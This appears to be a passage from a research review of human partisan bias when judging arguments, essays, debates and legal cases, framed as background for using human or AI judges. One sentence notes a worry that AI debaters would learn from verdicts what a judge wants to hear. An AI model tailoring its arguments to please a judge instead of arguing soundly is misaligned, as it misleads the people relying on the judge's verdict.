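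In another part of the session, students could choose which of 16 hidden arguments to read, knowing only which organization each came from. They tended to choose arguments from organizations they agreed with. A teacher or debate judge has to read every argument submitted, so this bias matters less for judging than for how people form opinions.

Ditto and colleagues excluded Taber and Lodge's experiments from their meta-analysis because the two sides' arguments had different content, so one side's might have been better. But a difference in quality would cancel out of the agreement gap, and Taber and Lodge had checked that the two sets of arguments received similar ratings on average.

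### Logic problems with political conclusions

None of these experiments can prove that a particular rating was wrong, because informal arguments have no agreed score. Logic problems make errors provable because they have a right answer. For example, the argument "All laws that save lives are good laws; some gun laws are good laws; therefore some gun laws save lives" is invalid, because a law could be good for some other reason, but a supporter of gun control may not notice.

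In *My Point Is Valid, Yours Is Not*, Čavojová, Šrol and Adamus (2018) asked people to judge whether arguments about abortion were logically valid. Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019) did the same with a range of American political issues in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*. In both papers, people tended to accept invalid arguments for conclusions they believed and to reject valid arguments for conclusions they didn't. Gampa and colleagues found this among both liberals and conservatives, and each side was better at spotting flaws in the other's arguments than in its own.

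These results show a loss of accuracy as well as an agreement gap. They also make it harder to defend the gap as a sensible use of background knowledge, since knowing about gun laws doesn't help someone judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. But formal logic is unfamiliar to most people, and someone who finds a problem too hard may instead judge whether the conclusion sounds true. Edwards and Smith draw this contrast, and argue that the bias they studied appears even when the arguments are simple.

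### Belief compared with quality

An agreement gap of one or two points is hard to interpret on its own. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, compared the gap with how much ratings rise when the argument is better. They ran three experiments on Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person rated how strongly they believed eight political claims and rated one argument about each.

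The good arguments, such as the one about Roe v. Wade, summarized the best case from a non-partisan educational website. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) gives the example of an argument citing the American gun murder rate, which is 25 times the average of comparable rich countries. The bad arguments restated their own conclusion or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Before the experiments, Deans-Browne and Singmann showed the arguments side by side to 49 other people to check that the good ones looked better.

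In the first experiment, participants rated good arguments above bad ones, but their beliefs affected the ratings about three times as much as the quality of the arguments did. Participants had been asked for their beliefs first, which might have suggested that beliefs were relevant to the ratings. So in the next experiment, Deans-Browne and Singmann had half the participants rate the arguments first, and the results were the same.

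The third experiment had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and used two kinds of bad argument. Some appealed to authority, while others were inconsistent, mixing evidence against the conclusion with evidence for it. For example, an inconsistent argument for legal abortion might include the claim that abortion protects women's health, then that it treats human lives as disposable, then that it protects women's control over their own bodies. The left-wing and right-wing versions of each inconsistent argument contained essentially the same sentences in a different order, followed by opposite conclusions. Left-leaning participants still gave higher ratings to the left-wing version, and right-leaning participants to the right-wing one. Because the two versions differed in little else, their conclusions are the obvious explanation for the difference in ratings.

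The figure of three depends on how bad the bad arguments were. This is easier to see in two related experiments from the same laboratory, which published the average ratings. In the 2024 experiment by Deans-Browne and colleagues, with 152 participants, each extra point of belief in a claim raised the rating of an argument for it by 0.30 points and lowered the rating of an argument against it by 0.35. A person at the end of the belief scale is three points from neutral, which gives an agreement gap of

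3 × (0.30 + 0.35) = 1.95

on a six-point scale. Good arguments scored 1.45 points higher than appeals to authority but only 0.79 higher than inconsistent arguments. The same gap of 1.95 is therefore either a third larger than the effect of quality or two and a half times as large, depending on which bad arguments one picks.

| Experiment | Bad arguments | Effect of belief | Effect of quality | Ratio |
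|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deans-Browne and colleagues | Appeals to authority | 1.95 | 1.45 | 1.3 |
| Deans-Browne and colleagues | Inconsistent | 1.95 | 0.79 | 2.5 |
| Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues | Inconsistent | 1.20 | 0.68 | 1.8 |

These ratios also describe only the most committed readers. In the 2024 experiment, someone with a mild opinion, one point from neutral, would have an agreement gap of about 0.65, which is smaller than the effect of quality by either measure.

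People with strong beliefs could also tell good arguments from bad ones. In both of these experiments, belief raised or lowered the ratings of good and bad arguments by about the same amount. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (2023), Deans-Browne and Singmann reduced the ratings to two categories, strong and weak, and analysed them with signal detection theory. By that measure, people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Deans-Browne and Singmann think the results may differ because the two analyses make different assumptions.

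In a much earlier study, Stanovich and West (1997) asked people to rate one-sentence arguments in an imaginary conversation, and had eight philosophers rate the same arguments as a standard. According to Deans-Browne and colleagues' summary, people's own beliefs predicted their ratings better than the quality of the arguments did. Outside the United States, *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of bias in 840 British adults who rated arguments about immigration.

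### Opinion and party

An American who opposes gun control is probably a Republican. If they rate an argument for gun control poorly, the reason might be their opinion of gun control or their dislike of Democrats. Removing the author's name can make the rating fairer only if the reason is their dislike of Democrats.

*Simple Logic Warnings Improve Climate Argumentation Across Prior Beliefs and Political Identities*, a preprint about three studies with 3,000 participants in total, statistically separates the effects of prior beliefs and political party. The researchers wrote logical and fallacious arguments on both sides of the climate debate, and recorded each participant's party and beliefs about the climate. When the arguments appeared in a neutral setting, prior beliefs affected the ratings far more than party or the quality of the logic did.

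The researchers also placed the arguments among hostile partisan attacks, but this did not increase partisan bias. Participants relied less on their prior beliefs and gave lower ratings to arguments they agreed with, perhaps because they disliked seeing those arguments alongside the attacks.

Party also has an effect of its own. In *The partisan penalty*, a preprint about four studies with 4,406 participants, people rated reasons for political positions they had endorsed or rejected. They gave lower ratings to reasons from the other party, even when they shared its position. For example, a Democrat and a Republican who both opposed a foreign war might each think less of the other's reasons. This alone does not prove bias, since the other party's reasons might have been worse. In the fourth study, the researchers therefore swapped the party labels on the same reason, and people rated it lower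 when it carried the other party's label.

Prior belief seems to be the larger influence when a reader sees only the argument, but a party label can shift the rating even if the reader agrees with the conclusion. A judge who sees both the argument and the label may have both biases. A more precise comparison is difficult because the two preprints used different tasks, and because people's party partly shapes their beliefs about climate change.

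### The average over 51 experiments

Estimates of the size of the bias vary widely between experiments. Ditto and colleagues started from more than 1,500 articles, book chapters and dissertations, and kept 51 experiments with 18,815 participants. To qualify, an experiment had to be American, include people from both sides, and ask them to evaluate closely matched information that either supported or challenged their politics. About half of the experiments varied the content of the information, as Lord and colleagues had done. The rest varied its source, for example by attributing the same welfare policy to Democrats or to Republicans.

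The average correlation was .245, and 39 of the 51 experiments found a statistically significant bias. The average was similar whether researchers varied content or source, and whether participants were students, online volunteers or a representative sample. But individual results ranged from .001 to .696. Ditto and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new experiment could be anywhere from almost zero to .486 (a d of about 1.1). None of the differences they examined between experiments explained this spread.

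The average correlation was .266 in the published experiments and .139 in the nine unpublished ones. This suggests that large effects are easier to publish, and that the overall average may be somewhat too high. But another statistical test found no sign of publication bias, and the unpublished experiments still showed a clear effect.

Ditto and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether one political side is more biased than the other. When they asked 951 visitors to a research website how well "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican, each party's supporters thought it fitted the other party better. In the experiments, the two sides showed almost exactly the same amount of bias.

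Baron and Jost (2019) dispute this conclusion in *False Equivalence*. They argue that researchers had chosen the issues and materials for other purposes, often in ways likely to produce bias on both sides, so the equal averages reflect those choices. They also cite research in which liberals score higher on measures of open-minded thinking, and they question whether the differences in ratings count as bias at all, since prior beliefs can be a legitimate reason for doubt. Ditto and colleagues replied that the experiments covered the central issues of American politics, and that a fair comparison has to give both sides similar reasons to be biased. They had also deliberately selected the experiments hardest to explain as rational use of prior beliefs.

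I

 think the reply works for the narrower claim.

Liberals and conservatives appear to be about equally biased when they face similar provocation, but the experiments cannot show whether the two sides face similar provocation in everyday life.

Even if liberals and conservatives are equally biased on average, a politically balanced panel may not be neutral on a particular topic. In three of the pooled experiments, people evaluated research on gun control, and two of these had results in opposite directions. In the experiment by MacCoun and Paletz, the correlation was .270 for liberals and −.248 for conservatives, so conservatives gave higher ratings to the findings that suited liberals. In the one by Kahan, Peters and colleagues, it was .072 for liberals and .352 for conservatives. A panel with equal numbers from each side would have leaned left by about half a standard deviation in the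 first experiment and right by about 0.3 standard deviations in the second. Chance probably accounts for some of this difference, since the groups were fairly small. Even so, anyone using a human panel as the benchmark for an AI judge should check the panel for bias on the topic in question.

### Intelligence and numeracy

In Stanovich and West's experiment with the philosophers, people with higher cognitive ability gave ratings that followed the quality of the arguments more closely. But Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed the wider research in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* and concluded that the size of a person's myside bias is only very weakly related to intelligence. In one experiment, American students considered whether the United States should ban an unusually dangerous German car, or whether Germany should ban an equally dangerous American one. They were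 more in favour of banning the German car, and students with high test scores were no more even-handed than the others.

Edwards and Smith's model offers one explanation. If people lower their rating of an argument they disagree with by thinking of objections, quick thinkers will come up with more of them. Taber and Lodge expected politically knowledgeable students to be more biased for this reason, and found that they were.

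Kahan (2013) reported a similar result for cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an obvious answer before giving it. People who scored highest were the most likely to reason in line with their ideology. Kahan's explanation is that people use their reasoning to protect their group's beliefs because sharing those beliefs shows loyalty to the group.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) asked people to judge from crime figures whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns had worked. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose that crime fell in 220 of 300 cities with a ban and in 105 of 125 cities without one. Because 220 is much larger than 105, a hasty reader may conclude that the ban worked. But crime fell in 73% of the cities with a ban and 84% of those without, so the cities without a ban did better. Participants who were good with numbers solved such problems more often, especially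 when they disliked the hasty answer. When the hasty answer suited them, they were more likely to accept it without checking. As a result, highly numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed about the data more than less numerate ones did.

Bago and colleagues, in a working paper on disbelief in climate change, raise two objections to this line of research. First, partisans differ in their prior beliefs as well as their loyalties, so what looks like an effect of loyalty may be an effect of prior beliefs. Second, the evidence about reasoning is correlational, and numerate people may differ from others in many other ways, such as having read more about gun laws. To test whether reasoning itself makes the bias worse, researchers would have to make some people reason more than others and compare the results.

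Researchers disagree about whether ability widens the agreement gap. Stanovich and his colleagues found little relation between the two, while Kahan found a wider gap among people with more ability. Neither result gives much reason to expect that choosing more able judges would narrow the gap.

### Low stakes and little training

Most raters in these experiments had no particular reason to be accurate. Edwards and Smith paid five dollars for a session of about 40 minutes, and Taber and Lodge gave course credit, regardless of how carefully anyone rated the arguments. Deans-Browne and colleagues excluded 34 of the 187 participants in their 2024 experiment from the analysis because they failed the attention checks.

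The raters also had almost no training. Edwards and Smith's students did three practice trials, whereas an examiner may have a detailed marking guide, sample essays and years of experience. And nobody could appeal against a rating or ask the rater to justify it. Taber and Lodge came closest to holding their students accountable, by telling them they would have to explain the controversy to other students. The students were still biased, but that task is very different from defending a grade to a parent.

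Professional judges could be less biased than these volunteers because they are more careful, or more biased because they know more and have firmer opinions. Ditto and colleagues' collection includes two experiments on people in public office, who evaluated policies rather than arguments. The correlation was .199 among 88 bureaucrats (not statistically significant) and .389 among 30 American mayors (statistically significant). These samples are too small for a reliable estimate, but they provide no evidence that experience in office removes the bias.

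## Partisan bias among teachers and essay graders

Teachers have more training than the laboratory volunteers and can face complaints about their marks, but many students still expect them to be biased. Professors in the United States lean left. *(Why) Liberal Faculty Don’t Discriminate Against Conservative Students in Grading* (al-Gharbi, 2019) describes how right-leaning students fear losing marks for their opinions.

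To test whether graders favor essays that match their politics, a researcher needs to know the grader's politics, which side the essay takes and how good the essay is. This is fairly easy in an experiment, because the researcher can write the essay. University records contain thousands of real grades but very little about what the students wrote.

### Two experiments on professors

*Fair and Balanced?* (Musgrave and Rom, 2015) came closest to the laboratory design. According to the summary in *Do professors favor liberal students?* (Woodzicka, Boudreau and Hayne, 2024), the experiment tested grading in political science by having instructors rate answers to political essay questions. Each answer strongly supported either the Republican or the Democratic Party, and instructors were told whether its author was a Republican or a Democrat. They could therefore be biased against the position,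 the student's party or both. Liberal instructors did not give lower grades to conservative students or higher grades to liberal students.

Woodzicka and colleagues give no effect size or confidence interval for this result, so readers can't tell how large a bias their finding of no difference rules out. An interval from −0.1 to 0.1 standard deviations would rule out a bias as large as the laboratory average of about half a standard deviation, but one from −0.4 to 0.6 would not.

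Woodzicka and colleagues worry that in such experiments, a professor who reads that a student is a Republican may guess the purpose of the study and take care to be fair. They therefore hinted at the student's politics with a photograph. They asked 98 American professors, 73 of them liberal and 25 conservative, to assess a short written answer by a fictional student called Olivia O'Connor. Some saw her with pink streaks in her hair, a nose ring and a colourful crocheted top. The others saw her with brown hair in a bun, pearls and business clothes. Everything else was the same, including her answer, which argued that university dining halls should stay open all night. Woodzicka and colleagues had made the argument somewhat logical but easy to criticize.

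The student's appearance did signal her politics to the professors, at least in part. On a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 6 (extremely conservative), they rated the student with pink hair 2.63 and the one with the bun 3.23, so the one with the bun seemed more moderate than conservative. But neither the student's appearance nor the professors' own politics had a statistically significant effect on how logical they found her answer.

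This result from Woodzicka and colleagues is weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds. Liberal professors rated the student about equally with a bun and with pink hair, but conservative professors rated her logic 4.17 out of 6 with the bun and 3.56 with pink hair. The researchers advise caution about this difference because they had so few conservatives. Their p-value of .075 also comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about .15.

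If equal numbers of professors saw each photograph, the published statistics imply that professors favoured the student who looked closer to their own politics by about 0.4 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to almost 0.9, and the laboratory average falls well within it, so the experiment can't show that professors are fairer than laboratory volunteers. It also tested only partisan bias towards the author, since a professor's politics hardly affect their view on whether dining halls should close at night.

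### What university records measure

Bar and Zussman (2012), in *Partisan Grading*, obtained 59,874 grades given between 2000 and 2004 in undergraduate courses at an elite American university. They looked up the professors in the county's voter registration records and kept the courses taught by a registered Democrat or Republican. Only 27 of the 417 professors were Republicans.

The Republican professors spread their grades more widely. They gave the top grade, A+, 8.0% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Democrats, and grades of C− or below 6.2% of the time, compared with 4.0%. Bar and Zussman then compared the grades that the same students received from professors of each party. A student with the sample's lowest score on the SAT, a university admissions test, could expect 0.54 grade points less from a Republican than from a Democrat. A student with a perfect score could expect 0.30 points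 more from the Republican, about the difference between an A and an A+.

Bar and Zussman had predicted this pattern because conservatives are less concerned about inequality. It may well reflect the professors' values, but it isn't myside bias, because a professor could give more A+ grades and more Ds without caring whether an essay defends the left or the right. Bar and Zussman had no data on the students' opinions, so they could not have detected a penalty for disagreeing with the professor.

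Bar and Zussman also found that Black students' grades, relative to White students', were 0.22 points lower with Republican professors than with Democratic ones. Without an independent measure of the quality of the students' work, they could not tell whether Republicans marked Black students too harshly, Democrats marked them too generously, or both. Estimating an AI judge's lean raises the same problem. The professors may also have taught differently, causing real differences in their students' performance.

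Kemmelmeier, Danielson and Basten (2005), in *What's in a grade?*, followed 3,890 students who entered a large public university in the late 1990s. Before their first semester, the students had placed themselves on a five-point political scale from far left to far right. The researchers compared these answers with four years of grades, controlling for test scores and family background.

Political orientation made no appreciable difference to grades in fields such as sociology, women's studies and cultural anthropology, where one would most expect a penalty for conservatives. In economics and business, conservatives did better. Among students who took such courses every year, average grades were about 0.07 to 0.15 points higher for each step to the right, depending on the year. By the fourth year, a conservative was about 0.18 points ahead of a liberal with similar test scores. Kemmelmeier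 and colleagues also report an advantage of about 1.5 points among students who kept taking both kinds of course, but only nine students took both in all four years.

Economics and business professors tend to be more conservative than sociologists, so the result could mean that they marked liberals down. Kemmelmeier and colleagues think this is very unlikely. Professors rarely know the politics of more than a few students, and large classes often use multiple-choice tests, which leave little room for opinion. Bias should make the difference larger in small classes, but it was about the same in classes with fewer than 50 students as in larger ones. Conservatives might instead find business more interesting and work harder at it. The comparison of class sizes is helpful but not decisive, because a class of 40 is still quite impersonal, and a professor can object to the opinion in an essay without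 knowing anything about its author.

According to Kemmelmeier and colleagues, two earlier studies (Van Laar and colleagues, 1999; Sidanius and colleagues, 2003) found that students with more racist beliefs had lower average grades if they majored in subjects like sociology, which looks more like a penalty. But neither study controlled for test scores, and both averaged each student's grades across all courses, so the low grades might have come from other departments.

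The largest of these studies, Woessner, Maranto and Thompson's *Is Collegiate Political Correctness Fake News?* (2019), also has the problem of averaging grades across all courses. It uses surveys of 7,207 students in their first and fourth years. Liberals reported higher university grades than conservatives, even after controls for test scores, demographics and family background, although conservatives had reported higher grades at school. Al-Gharbi puts the difference at less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale.

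A difference of this size could arise without any bias. Suppose the average grade is 3.0 in business courses and 3.4 in sociology courses, and every student gets the average. If conservatives take 60% of their courses in business and liberals take 40%, and the rest in sociology, conservatives will average 3.16 and liberals 3.24. These numbers are invented, but Kemmelmeier and colleagues did find that grades were lower in economics and business and that those courses attracted more conservatives.

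| Study | Grader's politics | Student's politics | What was graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musgrave and Rom | Known | Stated, and clear from the essay | Political essays |
| Woodzicka and colleagues | Known | Suggested by a photograph | An answer about dining halls |
| Bar and Zussman | From voter registration | Unknown | Whole courses |
| Kemmelmeier and colleagues | Guessed from the field | Known | Whole courses |
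| Woessner and colleagues | Unknown | Known | Whole degrees, as reported by students |

Only Musgrave and Rom's experiment measured the agreement gap for political arguments. The studies by Kemmelmeier and colleagues and by Woessner and colleagues provide evidence about net lean, because they examined whether one side's students get lower grades overall. None of the five studies can show how accurate the grades were.

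### How much bias should reach the grades

If professors were as biased as laboratory volunteers, universities should have a substantial net lean, because professors' politics are so lopsided. Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026), in *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, matched staff at 33 leading state universities to voter records. At the average university, 41% of the faculty were Democrats and 12% Republicans. Among those with a party, that is about 77% Democrats. With an agreement gap of half a standard deviation on both sides, their average verdict on a political essay would lean left by

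0.5 × (0.77 − 0.23) = 0.27

standard deviations. At Bar and Zussman's university, where about 94% of the professors with a party were Democrats, the figure would be 0.44. A faculty that one-sided is almost as biased as its individual members.

Very little of this bias would show up in a student's overall average, because most coursework has nothing to do with politics. Suppose a political essay counts for a fifth of a course grade and the professor marks it down by half a standard deviation, or about 0.37 grade points in Bar and Zussman's data. The course grade falls by 0.07 points. If one course in ten includes such an essay, the student's overall average falls by less than 0.01 points, which would be almost impossible to detect even among 7,000 students.

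One in ten is a guess, but Baum and colleagues provide some evidence that political topics are uncommon. They searched course descriptions at one university for topics such as diversity policies and gay and transgender rights. The average student took fewer than two courses whose descriptions mentioned any of these topics. This search would miss an essay on taxation or gun control, so the true number of courses with political essays is probably higher. Still, the rarity of political essays seems the best explanation for the weak results from university records.

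Students' own choices could also hide some bias. Baum and colleagues found that students who arrive as conservatives take more courses with Republican professors, while liberals take more with Democrats. Al-Gharbi notes that some conservative students keep their opinions to themselves. A student who writes a left-wing essay to avoid an expected penalty may get a good grade, and the records will show no penalty. But these choices can't explain a null result in an experiment, where the researchers decide what the student appears to think.

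### Whether the job makes graders fairer

Al-Gharbi argues that professors are fairer to undergraduates than their politics would suggest. They dislike arguing about grades and don't want bad teaching evaluations, so they often mark too generously. They also don't take disagreement with undergraduates very seriously, because they attribute it to youth or inexperience and the students will soon leave. Al-Gharbi says there is compelling evidence of political discrimination in hiring, peer review and doctoral admissions, where more is at stake for the professor. A new colleague or doctoral student, for example, may stay for years and challenge the professor's own research.

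If this is right, the professors have not learned to judge impartially, since the same people are biased in other parts of their work. But a lack of threat cannot be the whole explanation. Laboratory volunteers rate arguments by anonymous strangers who cannot affect their careers, and they are still biased. The prospect of complaints is a more convincing reason, because the volunteers have nobody to answer to. But it may mostly lead professors to raise low grades, which would protect weak essays from harsh marks without stopping professors from giving even higher grades to essays they agree with.

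Complaints don't explain the results of Woodzicka and colleagues either, since a fictional student can't complain. But the professors in that study knew that researchers would see their ratings, and may have been careful for that reason. Field experiments avoid this problem because the participants think they are dealing with a real student. In one that PsyPost describes, university administrators answered 65% of emails from a student presented as liberal and 66% from one presented as conservative. It is much easier to answer emails fairly than to judge essays fairly, but the result suggests that university staff can treat students equally even when they don't know anyone is checking.

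Marking guides could also help. Education Next (2021) recommends standard grading criteria to reduce racial bias. However, the specific questions in Celniker's experiments did not prevent bias. Woodzicka and colleagues found no significant bias, but a detailed guide cannot explain that result because their professors rated only three general statements, including one about whether the evidence was logical.

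There is even less evidence on training. *Teacher Bias in Assessments by Student Ascribed Status* (Gil-Hernández, Pañeda-Fernández and colleagues, 2024) reports an essay-grading experiment with 1,717 trainee teachers in Spain, which randomly varied what they knew about the student. The trainees favoured girls and students with highbrow cultural tastes, so their training had clearly not made them impartial. However, these are not political biases, and experienced teachers might do better.

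### The size of experiment needed

Gil-Hernández and colleagues could detect fairly small biases because they had so many graders. Woodzicka and colleagues had about a 60% chance of detecting a bias as large as the laboratory average, and much less chance of detecting a smaller one. If the demands of the job cut the bias in half, an experiment with one essay per grader would need about 500 graders, split equally between the parties, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Recruiting equal numbers would be hard in faculties with more than three Democrats for every Republican.

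Disagreement between graders also makes bias harder to measure. Kates, Paulsen and colleagues (2023) found that, in a large politics course, students with a similar understanding of the material could receive very different marks from different graders, even when the course followed good practice. Some graders are more generous than others. They suggest having several graders mark a few of the same answers so that the course can adjust for this. An experiment on political bias could also account for generosity by giving every grader essays from both sides. A generous grader would raise the marks of both, so the difference between them would show bias more clearly, and with fewer graders.

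## Partisan bias among debate audiences, tournament judges and court judges

Debate judges hear both sides of an issue, while essay graders usually read one at a time. Each debater has a reason to point out flaws in the other's case, so judges may learn of weaknesses they would have missed alone. Hearing both sides does little to help the least trained judges, who mostly side with the speaker they already agree with. Professional judges do much better, at least on legal questions.

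### Viewers of presidential debates

Jarman (2016), in *Motivated Reasoning and Viewers' Reactions to the First 2012 Presidential Debate*, asked people to rate Barack Obama's and Mitt Romney's arguments and to say who won each segment. Viewers tended to think their own candidate had made the stronger arguments and won. The debate had a new format meant to encourage deeper discussion of each topic, but Jarman found that partisan motives overwhelmed any benefit from it. A study of one debate can't show whether viewers would have been more biased under the old format.

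Republican and Democratic viewers who disagree about the winner may still be responding to the debate itself. If, hypothetically, 90% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats said that the Republican won, the average of 65% would suggest that the Republican did better, provided that both parties are equally biased toward their own candidates.

Viewers also hear other people's verdicts before giving their own. *Debating the debate* used a survey of 748 people in the days after the second presidential debate of 1996. Their opinions about who won were related not only to their earlier attitudes towards the candidates but also to the news coverage they had followed and their conversations about the debate. Some of the gap between the parties' supporters may therefore come from different news sources and friends. A large audience is also less reliable than its size suggests, because thousands of viewers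 may be repeating the same commentator.

These surveys measure something close to an agreement gap, but they mix several biases. Viewers know who is speaking, so they may favour the candidate, the party or the argument. "Who won?" is also vague, since one viewer may take it to mean who argued better and another who will gain votes.

### Voters on a debate website

Written debates leave better records. On the website debate.org, two users argued for and against a claim in up to five rounds, and other users voted. Voters gave their own position before and after the debate. They also said which debater had behaved better, written more correctly, argued more convincingly and used more reliable sources. Convincing arguments earned the most points. Durmus and Cardie collected 67,315 of these debates, with 198,759 votes, for *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (2018). Many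 users had posted profiles with their political ideology, religion and positions on issues such as abortion.

Durmus and Cardie tested whether a voter's views or the debaters' language better predicted the vote. For politics, they used only debates between a liberal and a conservative, and only voters who identified as one or the other. They trained simple statistical models to predict which debater each voter would give more points. Some models used only how well the voter's views matched each debater's, while others used only features of the debaters' language, such as length, politeness and the number of rhetorical questions.

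For religion, Durmus and Cardie used debates between people with different religious views, such as an atheist and a Christian. They kept only voters who had changed their position during the debate, and predicted which debater had convinced them. The table shows the accuracy of the best model of each kind. The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the side that won more often.

| Prediction | Baseline | Voter's views | Language | Both |
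|---|---|---|---|---|
| More points, political debates | 50.9% | 80.4% | 59.6% | 81.8% |
| More points, all topics | 51.8% | 74.0% | 56.9% | 75.2% |
| Changed the voter's mind, religious debates | 56.1% | 65.4% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| Changed the voter's mind, all topics | 57.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% | 65.7% |

In political debates, knowing whether the voter and debater shared an ideology was enough to predict about four votes in five. The language features used for comparison were crude, such as counts of exclamation marks and polite words, but even a better measure of argument quality could not have matched ideology. A model that uses only the text has to make the same prediction for every voter in a debate, so it must be wrong about some of them whenever they disagree. Durmus and Cardie calculated that the best possible model of this kind would predict only 75.35% of the votes in political debates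 correctly.

A large agreement gap can still produce a small net lean. Among 740 users who identified as liberal or conservative, 57.7% were conservative. If the voters had the same mix, and 80.4% on each side voted for the debater who shared their ideology, a conservative debater who argued exactly as well as a liberal one would receive

(0.577 × 0.804) + (0.423 × 0.196) ≈ 0.55

or 55% of the votes.

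The tests of religion and politics are not comparable, so religion may not matter less than politics, even though it seems to in these results. The religious test excluded anyone who held the same opinion throughout, and such people are probably the most biased. Religious labels are also less closely related to people's opinions than political ones. From users' positions on controversial issues, Durmus and Cardie could tell liberals from conservatives with 92% accuracy, but atheists from Christians with only 83%. A perfect model of the text could have reached 92.86% accuracy in the religious debates, so a better measure of quality might have predicted those votes much better than religion did.

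The biggest problem is that voters could see the debaters' profiles. A liberal could vote for a fellow liberal without reading the debate. Voters also chose which debates to vote on, and a conservative might not have bothered to vote after watching a fellow conservative lose badly. The 80% figure therefore probably overstates how far prior beliefs distort people's judgement of the arguments themselves. Following the same voters over many debates could help separate these explanations. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) partly did this by modelling audience members who had each responded to at least ten debates in a larger collection of 78,000.

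### Tournament judges

In competitive debating, organizers usually assign the sides, so students often defend positions they don't hold. Judges are supposed to decide who argued better, regardless of their own view of the motion. Most judges have some debating experience, and many competed themselves.

How often each side wins reveals little by itself about judges' politics, because a motion may be easier to defend than to attack. To detect partisan bias, a researcher would have to compare the decisions of left-wing and right-wing judges on the same motion.

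There is very little evidence of this kind. *The "dirty slate"* (2005), a thesis on parliamentary debate, analysed tournament results and surveyed people about the bias they perceived. Both the results and the survey pointed to political bias. But one thesis on one style of debate, now more than twenty years old, is a weak basis for estimating how biased tournament judges are today.

Researchers have paid more attention to other biases than to partisan bias. Henson and Dorasil (2014), in *Judging Bias in Competitive Academic Debate*, studied rounds at the Tournament of Champions, an American high school championship, from 2004 to 2009. To allow for differences in team ability, they assumed that if team A beats team B and B beats C, then A should beat C. Many results broke this rule. They found evidence that region and side affected decisions, but no evidence of bias by sex. An advantage for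 one side could come from the order of speeches or the wording of the motion, so it isn't evidence of political bias. An issue of the Monash Debating Review, a journal about competitive debating, includes studies of gender, of language, culture and religion, and of judges who favour teams from their own region.

Some American debate judges state their political preferences in their "paradigms", which are descriptions of how they decide rounds, published for students to read beforehand. The Free Press quotes one judge who promises never to vote for a list of positions that includes "capitalism good" and "neoliberalism good". In a more traditional paradigm, the judge asks students to value clarity over speed and to explain how each argument wins the debate. The National Speech and Debate Association replied, in a statement reported in Fox News' *Debate student calls out biased judging for hijacking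 events*, that the 47,000 paradigms on its website represent the judges' own opinions and that judges are asked on every ballot to remove bias. A few examples out of 47,000 can't show how common such judges are, or whether judges with neutral paradigms are fairer.

The association also defended paradigms because they let students adapt to judges with different views. Adapting helps students win, but if everyone adapts to a judge, that judge will hear mostly arguments he or she already accepts. Irving and colleagues had the same worry about AI debaters, which would learn from thousands of verdicts what a judge wants to hear.

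### Court judges, lawyers and law students

Court judges have far more training than debate audiences or tournament judges, and they have to give reasons for their decisions. But about three-quarters of Americans think judges' political views influence their rulings. Real rulings are a poor test of whether they do, partly because the cases that reach a judgment are often those most likely to divide judges. Some legal questions also require a moral judgment, so judges with different values can disagree without ignoring the law.

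Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, avoided these problems with an experiment. They asked 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public to decide how an ambiguous law applied in each of two invented cases. The researchers varied a legally irrelevant detail that might affect which side people wanted to win, and each participant saw only one version of each case.

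In the first case, the defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve near the Mexican border. The law banned leaving "junk" or "debris" there, and participants had to decide whether the containers counted. In one version, the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people entering the country illegally. In the other, they were construction workers who drank the water while building a border fence.

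In the second case, a police officer leaked confidential information to a family planning centre about someone applying for a job there. The officer knew the information was confidential but not that leaking it was a crime. Participants had to decide whether this ignorance was a defence under a law against "knowingly" violating the ban on such leaks. In one version, the centre offered information about abortion, and in the other it counselled women on alternatives to abortion. In both, the applicant secretly belonged to a group on the opposite side.

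Kahan and colleagues sorted participants by their cultural values, which are only modestly related to left–right politics. Two questions measured whether participants favored hierarchy or equality, and two measured whether they favored individual freedom or collective responsibility. In the water case, the researchers expected people who valued hierarchy and individual freedom to judge the aid workers more harshly, and people who valued equality and collective responsibility to judge the construction workers more harshly.

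The public behaved as expected. In the first group, 77% found that the aid workers had broken the law, but only 41% found that the construction workers had. In the second group, 52% ruled against the aid workers and 74% against the construction workers. The average effect of the irrelevant detail was

½ [(77 − 41) + (74 − 52)] = 29 percentage points

The next table shows Kahan and colleagues' estimates of this effect for each group, in percentage points with 95% margins of error. A negative number means people leaned slightly against the side they were expected to favour.

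| Group | Water containers | Police leak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 ± 9 | 16 ± 9 | 22 ± 6 |
| Law students | 8 ± 20 | 15 ± 18 | 12 ± 14 |
| Lawyers | −1 ± 22 | 5 ± 19 | 2 ± 14 |
| Judges | −6 ± 20 | −5 ± 14 | −5 ± 12 |

The public's average bias of 22 points is typical of laboratory volunteers. When a yes-or-no verdict divides people about evenly, a 22-point effect corresponds to a correlation of roughly .22, close to the average of .245 that Ditto and colleagues found for partisan bias. Judges showed no sign of this bias. Their margin of error runs from −17 to 7 points, so even at the top of that range their bias would be about a third of the public's.

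Judges may still have a small bias. Kahan and colleagues calculated that their results were twenty times as likely with no bias as with a bias of 10 points, but less than three times as likely as with a bias of 5 points. The evidence that lawyers are unbiased is weaker, because a bias of 5 points fits their results about as well as no bias. Law students' bias probably falls between that of lawyers and the public, but the experiment could not clearly distinguish them from either group.

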